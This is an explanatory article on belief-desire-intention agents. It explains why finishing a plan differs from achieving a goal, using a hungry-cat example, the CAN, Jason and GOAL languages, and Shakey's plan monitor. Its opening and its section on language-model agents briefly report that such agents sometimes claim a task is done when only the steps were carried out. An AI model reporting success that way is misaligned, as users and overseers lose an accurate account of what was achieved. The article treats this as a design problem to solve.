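# Plan completion and goal achievement in agents with declarative goals

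## Why finishing a plan is not the same as achieving a goal

An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of goals, usually by following a plan, which is a series of steps meant to bring a goal about. A plan is complete when the agent has carried out the last step, whereas a goal is achieved when the state it describes holds in the world. In a stable setting, completing the plan achieves the goal so regularly that a programmer can treat the two as a single event, as the designers of several influential agent systems did. Researchers in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) tradition, who organise agent programs around those three notions, later worked out how to keep the two apart. The distinction has become important again with agents that run on language models, which sometimes report a task as done when they have only completed the steps.

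### The hungry cat

*Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the difference with a hungry cat that knows there is food on a table. The cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. After the first jump, a person nearby takes the food away. The second jump succeeds and completes the plan, but the cat has not achieved its goal of eating because the food is gone.

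In another run, the person moves the chair instead, and the cat sitting on it can no longer reach the table. The cat makes a new plan to go up to a shelf, along it, and down to the table. On the shelf it finds some food, eats it, and never reaches the table. One plan failed and the cat abandoned the other halfway, but it still achieved its goal.

Whether the plan is complete and whether the goal is achieved are therefore separate matters, and they combine in four ways.

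| | Goal achieved | Goal not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Plan completed** | The cat reaches the table and the food is there. It should stop. | The cat reaches the table and the food is gone. It should keep the goal and look elsewhere. |
| **Plan not completed** | The cat finds food on the shelf. It should eat and abandon the rest of the plan. | The cat is still on the chair. It should carry on, or find another route if this one is closed. |

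The column alone determines whether the cat may stop satisfied. If the cat is still hungry, the row determines whether it continues with its present plan or finds a new one. The only other reason to stop is that the goal has become impossible, as it would if there were no food anywhere. A failed plan does not show that the goal is impossible. When the person moves the chair, the cat's first plan becomes useless, but the cat can still reach its goal by way of the shelf. For this reason, Winikoff and colleagues hold that an agent should not give up a goal merely because one plan for it has failed.

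Mistakes have different consequences when only the goal has been achieved than when only the plan has been finished. A cat that walks past food on the shelf because it planned to go to the table wastes some effort, but may still eat. A cat that counts itself fed on reaching an empty table stays hungry and stops looking for food. Anyone who relies on its report also stops looking.

### Beliefs, goals and plan libraries

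The cat stands in for a BDI agent. The BDI model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on practical reasoning, which is how people decide what to do. *Reasoning about Goals in BDI Agents*, by Morreale, Bonura and colleagues, divides this reasoning into two parts: deliberation, in which an agent decides what states of affairs to achieve, and means-ends reasoning, in which it decides how to achieve them. The agent's beliefs are what it currently holds to be true, and they can be false. The program stores them in a belief base and updates them as new observations arrive. The agent's desires, which most implementations treat as goals, are the things it would like to bring about. Its intentions are the desires it has committed to achieving.

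Most BDI agents do not invent their plans. A programmer writes a plan library in advance, and the agent picks from it. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, give a small example in the agent language AgentSpeak, for a robot that has to be at a certain location:

`+!l(X,Y): bc(B) & B > 0.2 ← go(X,Y).`

The part before the colon is the trigger, which makes the plan relevant when the robot acquires the goal of being at position (X,Y). The part between the colon and the arrow is the context, which the robot's beliefs must satisfy before it may use the plan. Here the battery charge must exceed 0.2. The part after the arrow is the body, in this case the single action `go`. A longer body can contain further goals, each of which triggers another plan, so the agent breaks a large task down level by level while already working on it.

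That line doesn't test where the robot ends up. The programmer clearly wants the robot to be at (X,Y) and expects it to believe it is there once the plan has run. But the world may change along the way, and if the robot ends up elsewhere, Hübner and colleagues point out that it has not achieved its goal and should normally try again. Without a test, the interpreter (the program that selects and runs plans) can't detect the failure.

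A declarative goal describes the state of the world the agent seeks. A procedural goal, by contrast, gives the agent only something to do, with no separate statement of the result. In *Goals in Agent Systems*, Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) record the older names "goals-to-be" and "goals-to-do", respectively. They also warn against confusing a procedural goal with a plan. An agent might have the goal of doing either of two actions, but it would still need a concrete plan to settle which. On their account, a plan is always a means to a goal, whether that goal is declarative or procedural.

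When a goal is procedural, finishing the plan achieves it. A robot whose goal is to wave has succeeded once it has waved. Hübner and colleagues find it useful to be able to run an AgentSpeak plan as a plain procedure, and they would not want the interpreter to require a test every time. Maintenance goals, such as keeping a battery charged, require the agent to preserve a state over time, so no final step can achieve them. Problems arise with achievement goals, the most common kind in the literature, when the programmer has a state in mind but the program contains only the procedure, because the procedure can finish without producing that state.

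### Why early systems took the end of the plan for success

The designers of the first practical BDI systems worked with procedures because their agents needed to act quickly. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, described the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), the ancestor of much later BDI software, and used it to control Flakey, a robot at the research institute SRI International. They imagined the robot as an astronaut's assistant on a space station. When an astronaut asks for a wrench, the robot works out where the wrench should be, plans a route and sets off. If it notices a warning light for one of the station's jets on the way, it should deal with the jet first and then go back to its errand.

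The planning programs of the time were poorly suited to such a day, because most of them worked out an entire course of action before making the first move. They searched a space of possible plans that grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and they took as long as the problem required, however urgent the situation. Much of the information a planner needs also becomes available only while the plan is being carried out. In Georgeff and Lansky's example of a drive to the airport, the choice of lane and turn-off depends on what the driver meets on the road.

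PRS replaced most of this search with ready-made procedures. Each has a condition that determines when it is useful and a body made up mostly of subgoals. The interpreter compares the conditions with the current goals and beliefs, places one suitable procedure on a stack, and starts executing it, working out the details of later subgoals only when it reaches them. A new belief can trigger a different procedure at any time, which is how the warning light interrupts the task with the wrench.

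Goals in this scheme stood for desired behaviours of the system over time, in deliberate contrast to the static world states of earlier planners. The notation could still express an end state, as a behaviour whose last moment satisfies a given condition. But the link between the steps and that condition came from the library. Georgeff and Lansky regarded each procedure, together with its condition of use, as expressing a fact about what certain actions bring about in certain circumstances. The person who writes the procedure asserts that fact in advance. Finishing the procedure achieves the goal as long as the fact is true when the procedure runs. When somebody has moved the food, it is not true, and nothing in the procedure shows this.

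Later BDI systems in this family treat a goal as an event that triggers a plan. AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, reduced the PRS approach to a compact logical language, and JACK offered a commercial version for Java programmers. An AgentSpeak goal looks like a description of a state, since it has the same form as a belief with an exclamation mark in front, but the interpreter uses it as a label for finding plans. When the plan's body has run to the end, the interpreter removes the goal without checking whether the agent believes the described state now holds. Another agent language, 3APL, went further in the version that Winikoff and colleagues discuss, which defined a goal as simply a procedure.

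Winikoff and colleagues explain the choice by the environments these platforms were intended for, which change too fast for an agent to deliberate at length. This is a strong reason to use a plan library but a much weaker reason to discard the description of the goal, because looking up a fact in a belief base takes little computation compared with searching through possible plans. An agent can select its plans from a library and still keep a statement of what they are for. The construct that Winikoff and colleagues went on to propose does this by attaching a success condition and a failure condition to a set of ready-made plans.

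PRS and its successors were meant to be reactive, and they did respond quickly to new events. But in the same year as Georgeff and Lansky's paper, Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, set a stricter standard, under which a robot that follows a plan without verifying that its operations have their intended effects is not reactive. Kaelbling accepted such behaviour for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings. A BDI agent that interrupts a plan to respond to a warning light meets this standard during the plan, but fails it at the end if it takes the plan's completion as proof of its effect.

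### What the agents lost

Without a description of the result, an agent cannot check whether it has achieved its goal. A cat that had only a plan for getting onto the table to eat would not notice that the table was empty, and it would walk past its dinner if the food were on a shelf. The agent also loses two other abilities.

The first is recognising that a goal has become impossible. The BDI theory that Rao and Georgeff published in 1992 requires an ideal agent to drop a goal once it has achieved it or no longer can. A program that holds only procedures can detect that a procedure has failed, or that no procedure in its library applies, but neither means that the goal is impossible. Unless its programmer has foreseen the situation and written a test for it into the plans, such a program will tend to give up too soon when the cat's route is closed but the food is still on the table, and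 to persist too long when the food is gone but every jump is still easy.

The agent also loses the ability to compare its goals with each other. Suppose the cat wants both to eat and to scratch the table, and there is food on the table and on the shelf. It can do both at once if it eats at the table. If it picks the plan that leads to the shelf, it creates a conflict that the goals themselves did not require. Goals can also help each other. Winikoff and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher John Horty and the computer scientist Martha Pollack, in which a traveller with a four o'clock flight considers attending a meeting. A meeting at the university at half past three would make the traveller miss the flight, but one at the airport would require almost no extra travel. To recognize such conflicts and benefits, an agent must represent the state each goal would bring about, and the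 name of a triggering event does not contain that information.

Morreale and colleagues trace the losses to a single cause, the software's failure to distinguish ends from means. If a program's goals are events or procedures, and its intentions are just the plans it is currently executing, then committing to an end is the same as running a means. Deliberation and means-ends reasoning become one process, so the agent has no basis for replacing a plan while keeping its purpose, or for reconsidering the purpose while the plan is going well. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues grant that a programmer can build an agent out of plans alone, with the goals specified only in the programmer's head. But they find this design too inflexible for changing surroundings, where a plan may fail for reasons nobody foresaw when writing it.

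### The parts of a language-model agent

Newer agents are built around a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. The model acts on the world through tools, such as a command line, a web search or a database connection. It writes a request to use a tool, and the surrounding program, called the harness, carries it out. The harness then adds the tool's output to the text so far and calls the model again, until the model writes a message to the user instead of another request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's software agent, whose tools include one for updating a written task plan. The complete record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and tool outputs, is called the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide to testing such systems, distinguishes the transcript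 from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

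## Writing a goal with its own success and failure conditions

Winikoff and colleagues introduced their construct for declarative goals as part of CAN (Conceptual Agent Notation), a small formal language that resembles AgentSpeak. In CAN, a programmer writes a goal as

`Goal(s, P, f)`

With this goal, the agent tries to achieve `s` using the plans `P`, and the goal fails if `f` becomes true. The success condition `s` and the failure condition `f` are logical formulas that the agent tests against its beliefs. `P` is a set of plans, each with a guard, which works like the context of an AgentSpeak plan. If several guards hold, the agent may run any one of the corresponding plans.

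The hungry cat's goal of reaching food looks like this:

```
Goal(atfood, findfood, nofood)

atfood = ∃X. foodat(X) ∧ location(X)
nofood = ¬∃X. foodat(X)
```

The condition `atfood` holds when the cat is at some place X that has food, and `nofood` holds when no place has food. The name `findfood` stands for the plans that survey the room, work out a route and follow it. `atfood` and `nofood` can never both hold. CAN assumes this of every pair of success and failure conditions, since a goal could otherwise both succeed and fail in the same state.

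A goal is a statement like any other in a plan body, so it can be one step of a larger plan. The cat first reaches food and then eats, as two steps toward an outer goal whose success condition is `not(hungry)`.

### Five properties of a rational agent's goals

Winikoff and colleagues arrived at the construct by asking what a rational agent's goals should be like. They compared earlier theories, including Rao and Georgeff's BDI logic, and settled on five properties.

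| Property | Requirement | How CAN provides for it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | The agent keeps a goal until it succeeds or there is a good reason to drop it. | Only `s` or `f` can end a goal. |
| Unachieved | The agent drops a goal as soon as `s` is true, and does nothing if `s` is true at the start. | The interpreter watches `s`. |
| Possible | The agent drops a goal as failed once it has become impossible. | The interpreter watches `f`. |
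| Known | The agent has a record of its goals. | The interpreter lists each goal on adoption and deletes it at the end. |
| Consistent | The agent does not pursue conflicting goals at the same time. | CAN does not enforce this, but the listed conditions make a separate check feasible. |

The requirements that a goal be persistent, unachieved and possible together describe the sequence of world states S₀, S₁, S₂, … that follows when an agent adopts the goal. The sequence ends at the first state where the success condition `s` or the failure condition `f` is true, and continues forever if neither ever is. This definition does not depend on whether a plan has been completed.

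The guarantee that goals are possible depends on how accurately the programmer's `f` identifies impossible goals, because the interpreter does not determine this itself. It stops when `f` is true, whatever `f` expresses, so a programmer can also use `f` to make an agent more or less stubborn.

The execution rules do not compare goals, so they do not ensure that an agent's goals are consistent. A cat following only these rules could try to eat the food on the table and the food on the shelf at the same time. Winikoff and colleagues sketch a check that the agent could make before it adopts a new goal. The agent collects each goal's necessary subgoals, which arise under every choice of plan, and its possible subgoals, which arise under at least one. If no possible subgoal of the new goal conflicts with a possible subgoal of an existing goal, the agent can safely pursue both. If necessary subgoals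 conflict, it has to choose between the goals. Otherwise, it has to choose compatible plans.

Resources complicate the check because the amounts needed add up across goals and subgoals. Suppose an agent has 50 units of energy. A new goal needs 20, and an existing goal has two necessary subgoals that need 25 each. The agent has enough energy for the new goal and either subgoal (20 + 25 = 45), but not for all three (20 + 25 + 25 = 70).

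*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, requires each goal to be free of contradiction in itself, but does not require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another. In its language, GOAL, an agent may have both the goal of being at home and the goal of being at the movies, because it can achieve them one after the other. The disagreement with Winikoff and colleagues is small. They object to pursuing conflicting goals simultaneously, so they would also accept an agent that holds both goals but works on one at a time.

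### The execution rule

When an agent executes `Goal(s, P, f)`, one of four things happens.

1. `s` or `f` already holds. The agent does nothing, and the goal ends at once.
2. `s` or `f` becomes true while a plan from `P` is running. The agent abandons the rest of the plan, and the goal ends.
3. `s` or `f` is true when the plan ends, but was false until then. The goal ends with the plan.
4. Neither is true when the plan ends. The goal stays, and the agent executes `P` again from the state it has now reached.

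Whenever a goal ends, it ends as achieved if `s` is true and as failed if `f` is true. Winikoff and colleagues define the whole rule by recursion. Let *run* be the sequence of states that results from executing `P` in state S, cut off as soon as `s` or `f` holds, and let S′ be its last state if it has one. Then:

```
exec(Goal(s,P,f), S) =
    ⟨S⟩                                 if s or f holds in S
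    run                                 if s or f holds in S′, or run is infinite
    run, then exec(Goal(s,P,f), S′)     otherwise
```

The last line allows the agent to retry forever, and a goal that never ends has neither succeeded nor failed.

An interpreter needs this rule broken down into single steps. In CAN, a running plan shrinks until only an end value remains. The value is `true` if the agent has carried out the last step and `fail` if the agent has got stuck. It is `ex(x)`, an exception, if a condition x that the interpreter was watching for has become true. In the rules below, B is the agent's beliefs, X is the set of watched conditions and Q is the rest of the current plan. The superscript in `Goalᴾ` marks a goal that is under way and is stored with a copy of its original plans.

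| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Gcopy | `Goal(s,P,f)` starts as `Goalᴾ(s,P,f)` | List the goal and store a copy of its plans. |
| G | Q takes a step with X ∪ {s, f} | Run the plan while watching `s` and `f`. |
| check | if B ⊨ x and x ∈ X, then Q → `ex(x)` | Interrupt the plan when a watched condition is true. |
| Gtf | `Goalᴾ(s,Q,f)` → `Goalᴾ(s,P,f)` if Q is `true` or `fail` | If the plan has ended either way, put the original plans back. |
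| Gx1 | `Goalᴾ(s,ex(s),f)` → `true` | End the goal as achieved. |
| Gx2 | `Goalᴾ(s,ex(f),f)` → `fail` | End the goal as failed. |
| Gx3 | `Goalᴾ(s,ex(y),f)` → `ex(y)` for any other y | End the goal and pass the exception outward. |

The check rule takes precedence over all the others. Otherwise, the interpreter could restart a plan that had just brought about `s`.

The rule Gtf separates plan completion from goal achievement. When a plan gets stuck, the interpreter tries the other plans in the set whose guards hold, and the goal receives the value `fail` only when none is left. When a plan completes, the interpreter discards those alternatives and the goal receives `true` immediately. In both cases, Gtf then restores the full set of plans.

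Gx3 matters when one goal is nested inside another. Suppose somebody feeds the cat by hand while it is looking for a way to the table. The outer goal's condition `not(hungry)` becomes true and interrupts the search with an exception. The inner goal of reaching food has neither succeeded nor failed, but it no longer serves a purpose, so the interpreter deletes it. The interpreter then passes the exception to the outer goal, which ends as achieved.

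The definition of *exec* refers to states of the world, but the interpreter has access only to the agent's beliefs, B. Winikoff and colleagues state that the definition and the interpreter agree, assuming that a condition holds in the world exactly when it follows from B.

### The moved food, step by step

Winikoff and colleagues trace the run in which the person moves the chair. The same rules apply when the person moves the food to the shelf. To keep the run short, let the cat have just two plans, and let each jump include the update to its belief about where it is:

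```
findfood:
  foodat(table) ∧ location(floor) : jump(chair); jump(table)
  foodat(shelf) ∧ location(table) : jump(shelf)
```

| Step | Event | Beliefs | Remaining plan | Goal `atfood` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cat adopts the goal. | location(floor), foodat(table) | `findfood` | active |
| 1 | It selects the plan whose guard holds. | location(floor), foodat(table) | `jump(chair); jump(table)` | active |
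| 2 | It jumps onto the chair. | location(chair), foodat(table) | `jump(table)` | active |
| 3 | The person moves the food, and the cat sees this. | location(chair), foodat(shelf) | `jump(table)` | active |
| 4 | It jumps onto the table. | location(table), foodat(shelf) | `true` | active |
| 5 | Gtf restores the plans. | location(table), foodat(shelf) | `findfood` | active |
| 6 | The cat selects the plan whose guard now holds. | location(table), foodat(shelf) | `jump(shelf)` | active |
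| 7 | It jumps onto the shelf. | location(shelf), foodat(shelf) | `true` | active |
| 8 | The check rule finds `s` true. | location(shelf), foodat(shelf) | `ex(atfood)` | active |
| 9 | Gx1 ends the goal. | location(shelf), foodat(shelf) | `true` | deleted as achieved |

At steps 4 and 7 the remaining plan is `true`, meaning that the cat has finished its plan. It starts again after step 4 but stops after step 7 because its beliefs have changed. An interpreter for the original AgentSpeak would have removed the goal at step 4.

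The cat also makes a pointless jump to the table. From step 3 it believes that the food is on the shelf, but the interpreter checks only `s` and `f`, which haven't changed, and not the assumption on which the cat chose its plan. A programmer who wants the cat to turn back earlier has to write a test into the plan.

Small changes to step 3 change how the goal ends. If the person takes the only food out of the house, `nofood` becomes true and the goal fails while the cat is still on the chair. If the cat records its arrival on the table before it notices that the food is gone, it will briefly believe that it and the food are both there, and the goal will end as achieved. If the cat deletes `foodat(table)` before it adds `foodat(shelf)`, it believes for one step that there is no food anywhere, and the check rule ends the goal as failed.

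### When the agent checks its conditions

The last of these problems arose because only plans could change an agent's beliefs in the first version of CAN, so Winikoff and colleagues had to write the person's interference into the cat's own plan for jumping onto the chair. Sardina and Padgham (2007), in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, added sensor updates in a successor called CANPLAN2. They also found that a CAN agent could go on pursuing a goal it had already achieved. CAN's rule for a whole agent advances any one of the agent's running plans by a step, so a goal in another plan can remain active after its success condition becomes true.

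Sardina and Padgham's remedy is a fixed cycle in which the agent advances one plan by a step, takes in all pending observations, and then ends every active goal whose `s` or `f` follows from its beliefs. They prove that an agent that starts with no achieved or failed goals has none at the end of any later cycle. Because the agent takes in all its observations before checking its goals, a cat that sees the food move from the table to the shelf no longer gives up in between. CANPLAN2 also prevents the agent from adopting a goal for which it has no relevant plan, and it restricts plan restarts.

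A programmer may sometimes want the agent to continue its plan after `s` becomes true. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues represent a goal as two lists of conditions, one that the agent tests while carrying out a plan and one that it tests when it has no plan. In their standard achievement goal, "drop the goal if `s` or `f` holds" is on both lists. If this condition is only on the second list, the agent finishes its current plan before testing it. This variant suits a plan whose last steps tidy up after the first ones, such as closing a door that the agent had to open.

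They also use the variant that checks only between plans to define the procedural goal. They set its failure condition to false and its success condition to `succeeded(g)`, a belief that the agent acquires when the plan for goal g finishes without an exception. A procedural goal therefore has a success condition like any other goal, but the condition is about the agent's own plan. Early BDI systems in effect gave every goal this condition.

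### The same behaviour in AgentSpeak

Hübner and colleagues showed that a programmer can get most of this without a new construct. They worked with Jason, an interpreter for an extended AgentSpeak, and described plan patterns, which are recipes for rewriting ordinary plans. Their basic pattern for a declarative goal `g` adds a test, `?g`, to the end of every plan for `g`, and puts one new plan before the others and one after them. Applied to the cat, it gives:

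```
+!atfood : atfood <- true.
+!atfood : foodat(table) & location(floor)
         <- jump(chair); jump(table); ?atfood.
+!atfood : foodat(shelf) & location(table)
         <- jump(shelf); ?atfood.
+atfood  : true <- .dropGoal(atfood, true).
```

The first plan applies when the cat already believes that it is at food, and it succeeds without doing anything. It has to come first because the patterns rely on the interpreter considering plans in the order they appear. The next two are the cat's original plans with the test added. The test succeeds only if `atfood` follows from the cat's beliefs, and if it fails, the whole plan fails, even though every jump succeeded. The last plan applies when the cat comes to believe `atfood` partway through. Its action `.dropGoal(atfood, true)` removes the plan for the goal, along with anything the agent had started to carry it out, and resumes the larger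 plan at the step after the goal.

Three of CAN's four cases therefore have a counterpart in the pattern. The exception is the case where the plan ends and the goal is still unmet. When the cat reaches the empty table, `?atfood` fails, so the plan fails too, and under the basic pattern the cat gives up. To make it try again, the programmer has to add a plan for the failure event, `-!atfood : true <- !atfood.`, after which the cat uses its second plan and jumps to the shelf. Hübner and colleagues extend the basic pattern with further patterns for retrying and for dropping impossible goals.

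To avoid being misled by a plan's result, CAN's interpreter disregards it and checks `s`, whereas the Jason pattern puts the check in the plan itself, so that the plan can succeed only if the agent believes the goal achieved. The programmer can then reuse Jason's existing mechanisms for handling failed plans. CAN's descendants also add the check to the plan when an agent is planning ahead instead of acting. For this case, de Silva's *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes* describes a rule that replaces the declarative goal with its triggering event followed by a test of the success condition, `!e; ?s`.

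The pattern also reacts more slowly than CAN's check rule, which runs before anything else in the plan it interrupts. Jason handles one event in each reasoning cycle, and the new belief `atfood` is one event among others, so the cat may take another step or two of its plan before the interpreter handles it.

Hübner and colleagues saw two advantages in their approach: it keeps the language simple and lets programmers adapt the patterns. A preprocessor applies the patterns, so programmers don't have to add the tests by hand. Hübner and colleagues described plan failure and `.dropGoal` informally, and Bordini and Hübner later gave a formal semantics for Jason's failure handling and some of its built-in actions. Readers who want to run such code can find the newer names, `.succeed_goal` and `.fail_goal`, which replace `.dropGoal`, in lecture notes from the University of Liverpool.

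Two of the three researchers behind the patterns have since moved the condition into the language. In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) give every plan an explicit goal condition, which the programmer writes after the symbol `<:` in their extended version of Jason. At the start of each reasoning cycle, the interpreter tests the goal conditions of all running plans, starting with the outermost goal because ending it also removes every plan beneath it. The researchers acknowledge that the tests take computing time, but accept this because the tests prevent unnecessary actions. Their general algorithm doesn't specify what happens when a plan runs out of steps and its goal condition is still false. They note only that, in practice, the interpreter then removes the plan.

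### Goals that disappear once the agent believes them achieved

GOAL, which is older than CAN, makes the link between beliefs and goals part of the definition of an agent. De Boer and colleagues describe an agent's mental state as a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ is its set of beliefs and Γ its set of goals. A pair counts as a mental state only if no goal in Γ follows from Σ. An agent therefore cannot adopt or keep a goal that it believes it has achieved.

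To preserve this condition, every action that changes the beliefs also removes goals. If Σ′ is the set of beliefs after the action, the new state is

⟨Σ′, Γ \ {ψ ∈ Γ : Σ′ ⊨ ψ}⟩

so the agent keeps only the goals that do not follow from its new beliefs. It needs no separate success condition, because the goal is itself the formula that the agent tests.

GOAL also has no plans. The programmer writes single actions, each with a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals. De Boer and colleagues give the example of an agent that buys books online, one of whose rules is

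`B(in_cart(book)) ∧ G(bought(book)) → do(pay_cart)`

The agent starts with the goal of having bought two books, one by Daniel Dennett and one by Michael Bratman. If it believes that a book is in its cart and has the goal of having bought that book, it may pay. Similar rules let it go to the shop, search for a book and put it in the cart. Γ also contains whatever follows from a goal and is not yet true, so the agent has a separate goal of having bought each book. Once it believes that it has bought the Dennett, that goal disappears, but the goal of having bought both remains and the rules for the Bratman continue to apply.

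A GOAL agent has no sequence of steps to finish, so it cannot mistake finishing one for success. It also reconsiders what to do before every action. A cat whose rule let it jump onto the table only if it believed food was there would not have made the pointless jump after step 3. Winikoff and colleagues consider GOAL's means of describing procedures too weak, because the programmer cannot write actions as a sequence. The order in which the shopping agent visits pages has to emerge from the conditions on its separate actions.

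### What the programmer has to supply

| | CAN | Basic Jason pattern | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success condition | a formula `s` for each goal | a belief with the same name as the goal | the goal itself |
| Failure condition | a formula `f` for each goal | none, unless the programmer adds a plan for it | none, but a rule can use the action `drop` |
| Means | guarded plans | plans with a test at the end | single actions with conditions |
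| Response to a finished plan and an unmet goal | built in: `P` starts again | the plan fails, and any retry needs another plan | not needed |

CAN requires the most from the programmer, and the failure condition `f` is the hardest part to get right. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable condition to the programmer, and the cat's program shows how easily that choice can go wrong. In Winikoff and colleagues' trace, the cat's initial beliefs don't mention any food, and it learns about the food on the table only when it surveys the room. If the interpreter treats a missing fact as false, as Prolog (the language of their prototype) does, `nofood` is true from the beginning and the cat fails before it has looked. The condition was supposed to express that there is no food, but it tests whether the cat knows of any. A safer version would also require that the cat has finished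 its survey.

In Jason, the programmer must make sure that the belief named after the goal appears. Hübner and colleagues program a museum robot with the goal `battery_charged`, but its sensors report the charge only as a number, so two extra plans add the belief when the charge reaches 1.0 and delete it when the charge falls below 0.2. The robot also has a goal called `patrol`, and the program deliberately never adds a belief of that name, so that the robot keeps patrolling until the night is over. A programmer who forgot to supply the belief would get the same endless activity.

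GOAL requires the programmer to specify how each action changes the agent's beliefs. If the specification of `pay_cart` adds the belief `bought(book)`, the goal disappears as soon as the agent pays, whether or not the shop has accepted the order. The goal is declarative, but carrying out the last step is again enough to end it. To avoid this, the programmer can specify that paying adds only the belief that the agent has paid, and have the agent derive `bought(book)` from the shop's confirmation.

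## Checking whether the success condition holds

The interpreters for CAN, Jason and GOAL test a goal's success condition against the agent's beliefs, because they have no other access to the world. The test's accuracy depends on where those beliefs came from and how old they are. It also depends on when the agent runs the test, since a condition can become true after the plan ends, or false again later.

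### Beliefs that a plan writes for itself

The semantics of CAN takes it for granted that an agent's beliefs match the world. Winikoff and colleagues also assume that actions always succeed, although they note that it would not be difficult to add an explicit check to the rule for actions. The cat's program relies on both assumptions. This is its plan for jumping from one place to another, leaving out the context:

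`jump(P1,P2) ← act(jump(P1,P2)); -location(P1); +location(P2).`

The first step moves the cat. The other two delete its old location from the belief base and add the new one, and no step checks where the cat landed. Suppose the cat jumps from the chair, slips on the edge of the table and falls to the floor. The cat now believes `location(table)` and `foodat(table)`, so `atfood` follows from its beliefs, and the interpreter treats the goal as achieved and ends it.

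The outer goal, whose success condition is `not(hungry)`, has the same weakness. The plans for eating are:

```
eatfood : foodat(X) ∧ location(X) ← act(eatfood); -foodat(X); sated.
sated : hungry ← -hungry.
```

After the eating action, the program deletes the belief `hungry` whether or not the cat has swallowed anything. Carrying out the last step is enough to end the goal, as with the GOAL agent that believes it has bought a book as soon as it pays.

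The repair is to sense before testing. The cat's program already contains an action for looking around the room, `surveyterrain`. If the survey also reports the cat's own position, the programmer can write:

`jump(P1,P2) ← act(jump(P1,P2)); -location(P1); surveyterrain.`

After the same fall, the survey adds `location(floor)`. The condition `atfood` is false, so the cat keeps the goal and tries again from the floor.

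The survey has to replace the step `+location(P2)`. If the programmer keeps that step and puts the survey after it, `atfood` becomes true as soon as the cat adds the belief, and CAN's check rule ends the goal before the survey runs.

The survey must also cover every belief the condition depends on. A sensor in the cat's feet would detect the fall, but not that the food was removed while the cat was in the air.

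Jason labels each belief with its source, which helps programmers keep observations apart from expectations. Beliefs from sensors have the label `percept`, and beliefs added by the agent's own plans have the label `self`. A plan can therefore end with the test `?location(table)[source(percept)]`, which fails if the only evidence for the cat's position is a belief that the plan added. The label does not show when the agent made the observation, so the programmer still has to make sure it is recent.

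An agent could also consult a record of what it has done. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, estimate how complete a goal is from the resources the agent has used and the effects it has brought about. They treat resources as a measure of effort, because an agent can use many resources and make little progress. They do not count actions, because driving a Mars rover to another site and switching on a light would each count as one. A record of actions can show that the agent has completed its plan, but whether it has achieved its goal depends on the effects.

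Harland and colleagues assume that an agent's beliefs are generally true and its actions generally succeed, though neither is guaranteed. This is reasonable for a rover with good sensors. It helps much less when the agent derives its beliefs from the expected effects of its actions. If nine out of ten jumps succeed, nine out of ten of the resulting beliefs are true, but the false one is always about the jump that failed, which is the case the test is supposed to find.

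### Monitoring plans on the robot Shakey

Robotics researchers met this problem before the BDI systems existed. From 1966 to 1972, the research institute SRI developed a mobile robot called Shakey. According to *Shakey The Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), it could perform tasks that required planning, route-finding and rearranging simple objects. It had a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. A program called STRIPS made its plans, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution.

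STRIPS models the world as a collection of logical statements, which plays the same role as a belief base. Each action has a precondition, a list of statements it makes true and a list of statements it removes. STRIPS searches for a sequence of actions that would turn the current model into one in which the goal holds. The result is a prediction. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) explained that it might be wrong on a real robot because an action may not have its intended effect, sensor data may be inaccurate, and small mechanical errors may accumulate.

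Fikes and colleagues wanted PLANEX to determine, at every step, whether the plan had produced the expected results so far, which part still needed executing, and whether the robot could execute that part from the current state. A list of actions does not contain enough information for this, so they stored each plan in a triangle table, which shows what every step needs and which earlier step, if any, provides it.

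In one of their examples, the robot is in room 1 and has to fetch a box from room 2. The plan has two steps: go through the door into room 2, and push the box back through the door. A simplified version of its triangle table looks like this:

| | True at the start | Added by step 1 | Added by step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1: needed for step 1 (go to room 2)** | The robot is in room 1. The door connects the rooms. | | |
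| **Row 2: needed for step 2 (push the box to room 1)** | The box is in room 2. The door connects the rooms. | The robot is in room 2. | |
| **Row 3: needed for the goal** | The object is a box. | | The box is in room 1. |

PLANEX uses parts of the table that Fikes and colleagues call kernels. A kernel consists of the facts that have to hold already if the robot is to finish the plan from a particular step. To find the kernel for step 2, take row 2 and every row below it, but leave out the column for facts that step 2 itself will add. The last row on its own is the kernel for the goal. In this example, the kernels are:

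| Kernel | Facts that must hold | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The object is a box, and it is in room 1. | It stops, because the goal is achieved. |
| 2 | The object is a box. The robot and the box are in room 2. The door connects the rooms. | It pushes the box to room 1. |
| 1 | The object is a box. The robot is in room 1 and the box is in room 2. The door connects the rooms. | It goes to room 2. |

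PLANEX tests the kernels from the goal backwards and stops at the first one it can prove from the robot's model. The robot then executes the corresponding action, and PLANEX tests again from the goal. If everything goes well, the robot carries out the plan in its original order.

If somebody has already brought the box to room 1, kernel 3 is true and the robot does nothing more. If the robot is already in room 2, it skips the first step. If it tries to push the box and neither the robot nor the box moves, kernel 2 is still true, so it pushes again. If it loses the box on the way and arrives in room 1 alone, kernel 1 is true, and it goes back for the box. If somebody has taken the box to a third room, no kernel is true, and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

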